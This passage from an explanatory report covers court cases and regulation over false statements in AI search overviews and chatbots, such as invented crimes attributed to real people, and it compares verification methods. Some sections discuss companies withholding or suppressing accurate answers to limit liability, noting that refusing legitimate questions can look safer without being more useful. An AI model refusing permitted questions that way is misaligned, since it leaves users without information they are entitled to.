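The Berlin court mentioned numerous links in its judgment, but it also said that users would understand the overview in the same way even if it made no express reference to its sources. A court that applied this reasoning to a false accusation could well decide in Google's favor. SKW Schwarz makes the conflict between the two courts look smaller by reporting that the Berlin court emphasized that a link supported each statement. Neither court has to follow the other, so until a higher court rules, the outcome may depend partly on where the victim sues.

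### Grok and a doctor in Aachen

Before the Munich ruling, the Hamburg Regional Court had also held a company responsible for its AI's statement about an organization. In an interim order of September 23, 2025, it banned a claim by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. Campact says it is funded by donations. Grok posts its replies publicly under its own account, which makes it harder for the operator to argue that it is only showing users what others have written.

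The claim that Campact received public money was damaging mainly because the group presents itself as independent of the government. Receiving such money is not disgraceful in itself, but an invented detail can harm an organization even if it accuses nobody of a crime.

The Aachen Regional Court applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode on September 24, 2026. The case began when a colleague told a senior doctor what came up in a search for his name and "Freistellung" (suspension from work). According to AI Mode's answer, as described by Schebitz (2026) in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement.

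None of it was true of him. The AI had apparently attached his name to the story of another former senior employee of the same university hospital. The newspaper articles it linked as sources didn't name him.

The doctor wrote to Google the same day, August 28, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also had no effect. The court then banned the three versions of the text the doctor had challenged, less than four weeks after his colleague's warning. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the judges already knew that the criminal case had involved someone else.

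The judges also said that Google could easily have discovered the mistake by asking its own AI about the doctor's objections. That would be a poor test, since a chatbot may agree with an unjustified complaint. Reading the linked articles would have been better. As in Munich, the judges relied partly on Google's knowledge of the error, so this case also leaves open what Google owes people who haven't complained.

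| Court and date | Disputed text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 10, 2025 | An overview that proved not to be false | Claim dismissed, but liability possible in principle |
| Hamburg, September 23, 2025 | Grok's claim about Campact's funding | Interim ban |
| Munich, May 28, 2026 | Overviews that accused two publishers of scams | Interim ban on most of the claims |
| Berlin, June 1, 2026 | Lists of imitation perfumes | Claim dismissed |
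| Aachen, September 24, 2026 | AI Mode's account of a doctor's supposed crime | Interim ban |

### For and against the Munich reasoning

*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the intellectual property law firm Grünecker, favors the Berlin approach. Search engines have long ranked, organized and presented other people's pages automatically, and the firm questions why writing the result in sentences should make Google its author. An overview also responds to one user's query and draws on outside material. If Google is liable for every overview, it may suppress many accurate ones. The firm adds that the EU's non-binding code of practice on AI-generated content calls for transparency and risk management from providers and doesn't treat them as authors of everything their models produce.

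Suppression is most clearly a danger when the scam is real. A dishonest shop could complain about an accurate warning, and Google would then have to prove what the shop's customers had said. Removing the warning would be easier, and the readers who most needed it would have no way of knowing it was gone.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno defends the Munich judgment. He describes an overview as authorship because it confirms the user's suspicion, rearranges the sources into a new account and adds claims that none of them made. He particularly likes the court's answer to the argument from necessity, which is that courts excused search engines from checking because the web would be unusable without them, but people can use the web without overviews.

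On this view, readers would lose less from suppression than critics fear. If Google stopped showing overviews for searches about scams, readers could still find the customers' complaints through the links below, under the names of the sites that published them. The defenders can also point out that the publishers had nobody else to sue over the invented connection.

Vetrugno's claim that German courts are converging is too strong. His list leaves out the Berlin court, and the Frankfurt court, which he includes, dismissed the claim before it. He also cites a May 2026 ruling from Hamm, made under unfair-competition law, that allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That appeal could produce the court's first guidance, though under a different law.

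The defenders have the better argument when an overview invents a claim or attaches it to the wrong person or company, because no page made that false claim about them. The critics are more convincing when an overview accurately reports someone else's accusation, since the victim may be able to sue the accuser. The Munich court held Google responsible for both the invented claims and the reworded complaints in its overviews, but a higher court could treat the two differently.

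### Ashley MacIsaac in Canada

The Canadian case had clearer evidence of harm than most. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI overview wrongly identified him as a sex offender. The system had apparently mixed his biography with that of another man with the same surname. The First Nation later apologized.

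MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. He said the overview had listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and had described him as being on the national sex offender registry (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

Canadian law would have made some parts of the case easier than U.S. law. Once a plaintiff shows that a damaging statement about them reached someone else, the defendant generally has to prove it was true or rely on another defense. Unlike Walters, MacIsaac could also name an organization that had believed the false statement and acted on it.

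But MacIsaac ended the lawsuit by filing a notice of discontinuance on July 29, 2026, so no court will rule on these points in his case. That leaves Canada without a judgment on whether an overview is Google's own statement. A plaintiff may withdraw because of a settlement, the cost or a weakness in the case, so the withdrawal doesn't show that Google would have won.

### The duty to keep personal data accurate

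People in the EU also have an option that doesn't depend on damage to their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations that process personal data to keep it accurate, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong for the purpose it's used for. People can ask an organization to correct their data, and complain to a data protection regulator if it doesn't.

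In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb relied on this duty in a complaint to Austria's regulator, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without also blocking other information about the person. A wrong birthday would hardly support a defamation claim, because it wouldn't make anyone think less of the person.

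Noyb filed a second, much more serious complaint in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. It also gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which made the invented crime more believable. Noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false information and adjust its model.

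ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people and stopped repeating the accusation about Holmen. Noyb argued that this wasn't enough, because the false association might still be in the model. The dispute is partly technical, because a language model has no record called "Holmen" that an engineer can open and edit, so preventing a false answer is different from correcting a database entry. But a person harmed by the answer has little reason to care how the model stores it, and the GDPR doesn't excuse inaccurate data just because it comes with a warning.

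The GDPR's duty of accuracy could also help someone an AI system misquotes. If an overview credits Ruth Adeyemi with an opinion she never expressed, that is false information about her, even if the opinion is respectable. She could ask for a correction without showing that anyone thought less of her. The Ferrow Courier could not use this route if the overview falsely named the newspaper as its source. The GDPR protects only people, so LG München I held that it did not apply to the two publishers.

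## What reduces these errors, and who can require it?

A court order stops a false statement only after someone has found it. Companies can catch some errors before a summary appears, and regulators can press them to try. But most regulators now examining AI Overviews are more concerned with publishers' traffic and income than with accuracy.

### Matching quotations

The simplest check applies to text in quotation marks. A program searches the cited page for the quoted words, and if it doesn't find them, the system drops the quotation or rewrites the sentence. This would have caught Perplexity's "drastic pay reductions", a phrase Sharon Graham never used. In the test with clinical guidelines, such a search rejected few quotations from most models but many from three smaller ones.

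The check rarely misses invented wording, but it can wrongly flag a genuine quotation that an assistant has translated or taken from a page the program doesn't search. It also doesn't verify who spoke, although under the EBU's toolkit for AI companies, answers should identify the right speaker as well as match the source's exact words.

### Checking every claim first

A verifier is a model that compares each atomic claim with the source before the reader sees the summary. The system then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. (Simply telling the writing model to avoid inaccuracies is cheaper, but it made most models exaggerate more in the test on medical abstracts.)

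Two numbers describe a verifier. Its miss rate *m* is the share of unsupported claims that it passes, and its false-alarm rate *f* is the share of supported claims that it rejects. If *u* is the share of claims that were unsupported to begin with, the share after checking is:

unsupported share = *um* ÷ (*um* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 11% are unsupported, as in the audit of trending searches. It misses 20% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the supported ones. It therefore catches 88 of the 110 unsupported claims, passes the other 22, and rejects 89 of the 890 supported claims. Readers then see 823 claims, of which 2.7% are unsupported. The table compares this verifier with two others, using invented error rates for all three.

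| Verifier | Unsupported claims shown | Supported claims removed | Claims left | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 0 | 1,000 | 11.0% |
| Misses 20%, false alarms 10% | 22 | 89 | 823 | 2.7% |
| Misses 10%, false alarms 20% | 11 | 178 | 723 | 1.5% |
| Misses 70%, false alarms 20% | 77 | 178 | 789 | 9.8% |

The first verifier cuts the error rate by three quarters, but half of the claims it removes are correct. A stricter setting catches 11 more errors but also removes 89 more correct claims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the subject. Losing a correct kick-off time, for example, does little harm. A company could use a strict setting for accusations and a looser one for sports.

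The last verifier in the table shows how weak a check for exaggeration could be. It catches 30% of the bad claims and passes 80% of the good ones, for an average of 55%, which is what GPT-5 scored at spotting changed meanings in conversation summaries. It would remove 178 sound claims and barely reduce the error rate. Real verifiers do better on some kinds of error, such as wrong speakers, so a disproportionate number of the errors that reach readers would be escalations. Like other claim-by-claim checks, a verifier could also miss cases where a summary merges two people into one.

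A verifier's usefulness also depends on what the system does with rejected claims. If the system withheld an overview whenever one claim failed, the first verifier would block about three quarters of error-free overviews with 13 claims (1 − 0.9¹³, if false alarms are independent). Removing only the rejected sentence keeps more of the answer but can change the meaning of what is left. If a verifier wrongly removed Marsh's accusation and kept the town's denial, readers would see only one side of the dispute.

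Checking also takes time. Checking 13 claims in an overview against each of eight cited pages requires 104 comparisons. A system can run many of these at once, but someone waiting for search results will notice a delay that would not matter in a summary of yesterday's meeting.

### Staying closer to the source

Another approach gives the model less freedom when it writes. *Where did you get that?* tested this for intelligence analysts, who can't report anything without knowing its source. A program called occams first picked the most important sentences from the documents. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote them as a readable paragraph, with instructions not to add anything. The researchers compared these hybrid summaries with ones that GPT-3.5 wrote directly from the documents.

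Software matched each summary sentence with the three source sentences closest to it in meaning, and three people judged whether those sentences supported it. The hybrid summaries had full support more often for all three kinds of text tested: news articles, reports on cyber attacks and updates on disasters. Their rate of full support was at least 74% for the news and cyber attack summaries and 58.9% for the disaster updates, which were much messier.

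The judges also marked when a source sentence contradicted the summary.

| Texts and judges | Hybrid summaries | Summaries written directly |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Cyber reports, general analysts | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Cyber reports, security experts | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Disaster updates | 8.9% | 8.9% |

These differences rest on few cases. Each percentage comes from 90 judgments (three people's verdicts on each of 30 sentences), so the news result is 5 contradictions against 12. The comparison also favored the hybrids, because their supporting sentences came from the short extract they were based on. That extract was typically about five sentences long, so the judges saw much of what the model had used.

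Contradictions often came from the matching rather than the summary. In a separate test, a human-written summary stated that people in Arab countries consider the soles of shoes the ultimate insult. The best match supported this, but in the next ones the worst insult was throwing a shoe or hitting someone with one.

The hybrid method did not appear to lose much content, since both kinds of summary were about equally similar to human-written ones by automatic measures. But rewriting still introduced errors. One hybrid summary changed "likely" to "highly likely" in a statement about whether attackers had broken into a network. Another reported that a widow had known an alleged gunman for almost ten years, when the source said they had been married that long. Extraction probably does more to prevent insertions than escalations, because the model can strengthen a sentence even when it starts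 from a short text.

A system could avoid rewriting by showing the extracts themselves, as search engines did before overviews, but companies might not want to do this. *Where did you get that?* quotes research by Worledge and colleagues in which moving from extracts towards freely written answers made the answers seem up to 200% more useful. The same change also cut the share of properly cited sentences by up to 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations.

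Linking to a passage instead of a whole page, as many of Google's links already do, should reduce that checking time. But the link has to go to the right passage, and the analysts' study found a trade-off in how to choose it. The study compared two ways of matching human-written summaries with single source sentences. One measured similarity in meaning, which can be high even when two sentences disagree about a date. The other used a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. The similarity method found better support, but 10% of judgments on its matches were contradictions, compared with none for the other method.

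Passage links also don't help the large majority of readers, who never open a citation. Printing the supporting sentence under the claim would reach more of them but make the overview longer.

### Withholding the answer

A company can also decide not to show a summary, as Apple did when it suspended summaries for news apps. According to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026), Google told the Italian communications regulator that whether an overview appears depends on factors such as the user's location, account type and age, and on Google's standards for relevance and quality. A rule about named people would therefore not require a new kind of product.

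A good rule would be hard to write, though. Blocking overviews for queries that contain both a name and a word like "scam" would protect the Ferrow dentist from the question in the earlier example, but it would not have helped James Keene, because "Jimmy Keene net worth" contains no accusation. Google could instead check the finished text and withhold any overview that accuses a named person of a crime. That would have stopped the false claim that Keene had murdered three women, but it would also block an accurate account of Larry Hall's conviction.

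Withholding answers can make a system look more accurate without making it more useful. The EBU's toolkit counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone testing a safeguard should also measure how many questions go unanswered and how long the answers take. Two of the four researchers work at Google.

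Zhou and colleagues propose a program for handling sources with an undisclosed interest, such as a paid reviewer. It could pass an overview, send it to a person for review, withhold it, or add a note about the source's interest. A note would suit the Courier's report, where the summary could say that Marsh, whose firm built the bridge, accused the town of skipping inspections. Zhou and colleagues have tested only the program's logic, on artificial records, so there is no evidence yet that it improves real answers.

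A less drastic alternative is to ask the user which Colin Marsh they mean, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for most of the ambiguous Irish queries. This helps only if the system detects that more than one person has that name.

### Complaining about an overview

A reader who notices an error can press a thumbs-down button. Google told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that this feedback is an effective way to deal with systemic factual problems. In its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA accepts that the feedback gives Google useful information, but notes that publishers can't see what Google collects. A click is also a poor way to explain that an overview has confused two people.

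Someone who wants a particular statement removed can complain to Google through its online form or by lawyer's letter. In the recent court cases, Google's replies ranged from a refusal in Aachen to, by Keene's account, an apology. Keene and the Munich publishers both said that similar statements appeared after they complained, so even an apology doesn't necessarily mean the problem is fixed.

Because an overview's text changes often, anyone complaining should keep a dated copy of the query, the whole answer and its links. If Google refuses, people in the EU can also turn to a data protection regulator. Otherwise they usually have to go to court.

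### The UK's rules on attribution

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in regulating attribution directly. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to impose rules on the company's conduct. The first rule, set out in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, came into force on December 3, 2026, and is due to last until October 2030.

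The rule requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to give users a clear way to reach it. Google must also explain publicly how it does this and how it ensures and measures factual accuracy. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, that explanation should include how publishers can report inaccurate attributions and what Google does about factual errors.

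The attribution rule's wording seems to fit some false attributions better than others. If an overview credits the BBC with the Courier's report, Google has attributed the Courier's content to the wrong publisher. If an overview invents a lawsuit and cites the Courier, Google could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the invented sentence isn't the Courier's content. Google's duty to explain how it handles factual errors would still cover the invention, but wouldn't require Google to remove it.

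Many respondents wanted a minimum standard for attribution or a requirement to make it prominent. Google replied that it already has an incentive to credit its sources, and that a stricter rule could force it to show dozens of irrelevant ones. The CMA included neither demand in the final rule and left the design to Google.

The CMA also dropped an expectation that Google would publish measures of its accuracy. It reasoned that AI answers can never be completely accurate, that singling out Google could put it at a disadvantage, and that nobody had shown Google to be less accurate than comparable services. The second reason is fair, since readers couldn't compare Google's figure with a competitor's. But without figures, outsiders can't tell whether Google's steps are working. The CMA can still demand evidence privately, and Google has to send it regular compliance reports.

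Some publishers had asked for a process to correct misattributed content. The CMA refused because complaints might come from a large share of the several billion websites in Google's index, which is a reasonable concern about a process open to every website. A process limited to damaging statements about identifiable people would presumably receive far fewer complaints. However, the rule exists to protect publishers in their dealings with Google, not the people described in overviews.

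A publisher's other remedy is to withdraw its pages from the overviews. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google has three more months to let publishers do this page by page, and it must not rank them lower in ordinary results for doing so. Google argued that withdrawing a page wouldn't solve systemic errors, because its answers vary each time. Withdrawal can also make things worse for someone an overview has defamed. The rule defines a publisher as anyone who puts content on the web, so Marsh the dentist could withdraw his own site. The overview would then lose the page that best distinguishes him from the builder but keep the forum post.

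### Complaints in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism and freedom of information. National regulators can refer a suspected breach to the European Commission, which can investigate, order changes and impose fines.

AGCOM, the Italian regulator, made such a referral about AI Overviews and AI Mode on April 29, 2026, after a complaint from the newspaper publishers' federation. The federation's main concerns were lost traffic and media diversity, but it also argued that overviews could spread invented or misleading information that readers could not easily check. Google replied that AGCOM had no power to demand the information it requested, but answered anyway and described both human and automated checks. AGCOM decided the answers did not fully resolve its concerns, particularly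 about pluralism.

Germany's regulator sent the Commission a similar request. A coalition of media and digital organizations had complained to the regulator in September 2025, as Brooker (2025) reported in *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*. MLex's *Google sees complaint over AI Overviews* (2025) lists the risk of misinformation among the coalition's objections. One false overview about Marsh would hardly count as a systemic risk, but a pattern of false accusations might.

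The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* describes the first rulings by German media regulators, which treat AI answers as the companies' own content and hold that the Act's liability exemption doesn't cover them. The Munich court reached a similar conclusion, but the regulators were concerned that summaries make journalism less visible. Google disputed the regulators' jurisdiction when the proceedings began in January 2026.

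Competition cases involve the most money but have the least to do with accuracy. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content without paying them properly or giving them a real chance to refuse, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices*. Five French publishing and marketing groups added a complaint in October 2026. The case could end in binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. In their public statement, the groups discuss visibility, traffic, business models and control over content, but not false statements.

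Outside the EU, Turkey's competition authority has ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, as Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Türkei*. An opt-out gives publishers some bargaining power over accuracy because they can threaten to withdraw, but it gives none to the people named in an overview.

The EBU called for continuing independent monitoring of AI assistants when it published its results in October 2025. Its standards are much more specific about false attribution than the regulators' rules, but it cannot enforce them.

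| Body or law | What it can require | Is accuracy about people covered? |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Reasonable steps on attribution, explanations, an opt-out for publishers | Only through explanations of how Google handles errors |
| Commission, Digital Services Act | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Possibly, if errors form a pattern |
| Commission, competition law | Changes in conduct, fines | Not a stated concern of the current case |
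| German media regulators | Compliance with media law | Not the focus of their rulings |
| Turkish competition authority | An opt-out for publishers | No |
| EU data protection regulators | Correction or erasure of personal data | Yes |
| EBU | Nothing | Yes, in answers about the news |

### Would liability make companies careful or silent?

Since few regulators deal with false statements about individuals, much of the pressure on companies comes from lawsuits. Liability gives a company a reason to pay for verifiers and read complaints, but also a reason to say nothing. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses that they could confuse with others.

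A simple calculation shows why withholding can be the cheaper choice. Suppose that an overview earns the company *v*, that its accusation is false with probability *p*, that a false accusation leads to a successful claim with probability *q*, and that each such claim costs *L*. Showing the overview pays only if:

*v* > *p* × *q* × *L*

If *v* is one cent, *q* is one in a thousand and *L* is €10,000, then *p* has to be below 0.1%. These figures are invented, but the first verifier in the earlier example left 2.7% of claims unsupported. At that error rate, the company would do better to drop accusations than to check them. It would also ignore most of a true warning's value to readers, because someone who avoids a dishonest shop might save hundreds of euros, none of which goes to Google.

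Manic's prediction is more convincing for a question about whether Marsh is honest than for a list of dentists in Ferrow with their addresses. Defamation law applies to damaging statements, so the list carries little legal risk, and Google would have no obvious reason to leave Marsh out of it. If Google did start avoiding ambiguous names altogether, some of the harm would fall on people like Marsh, who would lose customers because they share a name with someone else.

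In the LG München I case, later overviews distinguished Verlagshaus24 from the dubious business, which shows that an error can be corrected without removing the warning. But this is only one case, and nobody outside Google knows whether the complaint caused the change.

How much companies suppress will probably depend on what they have to prove. Checking whether the cited page made an accusation is much easier than showing the accusation is true. If the easier check were enough, Google could remove an invented claim without deciding whether the shop is honest, and could rewrite a real complaint as "three reviewers said they never received their orders". Readers would still see the warning and know who made it. But the Munich court didn't decide whether that check is enough, so a cautious company still has a reason to leave the complaint out.
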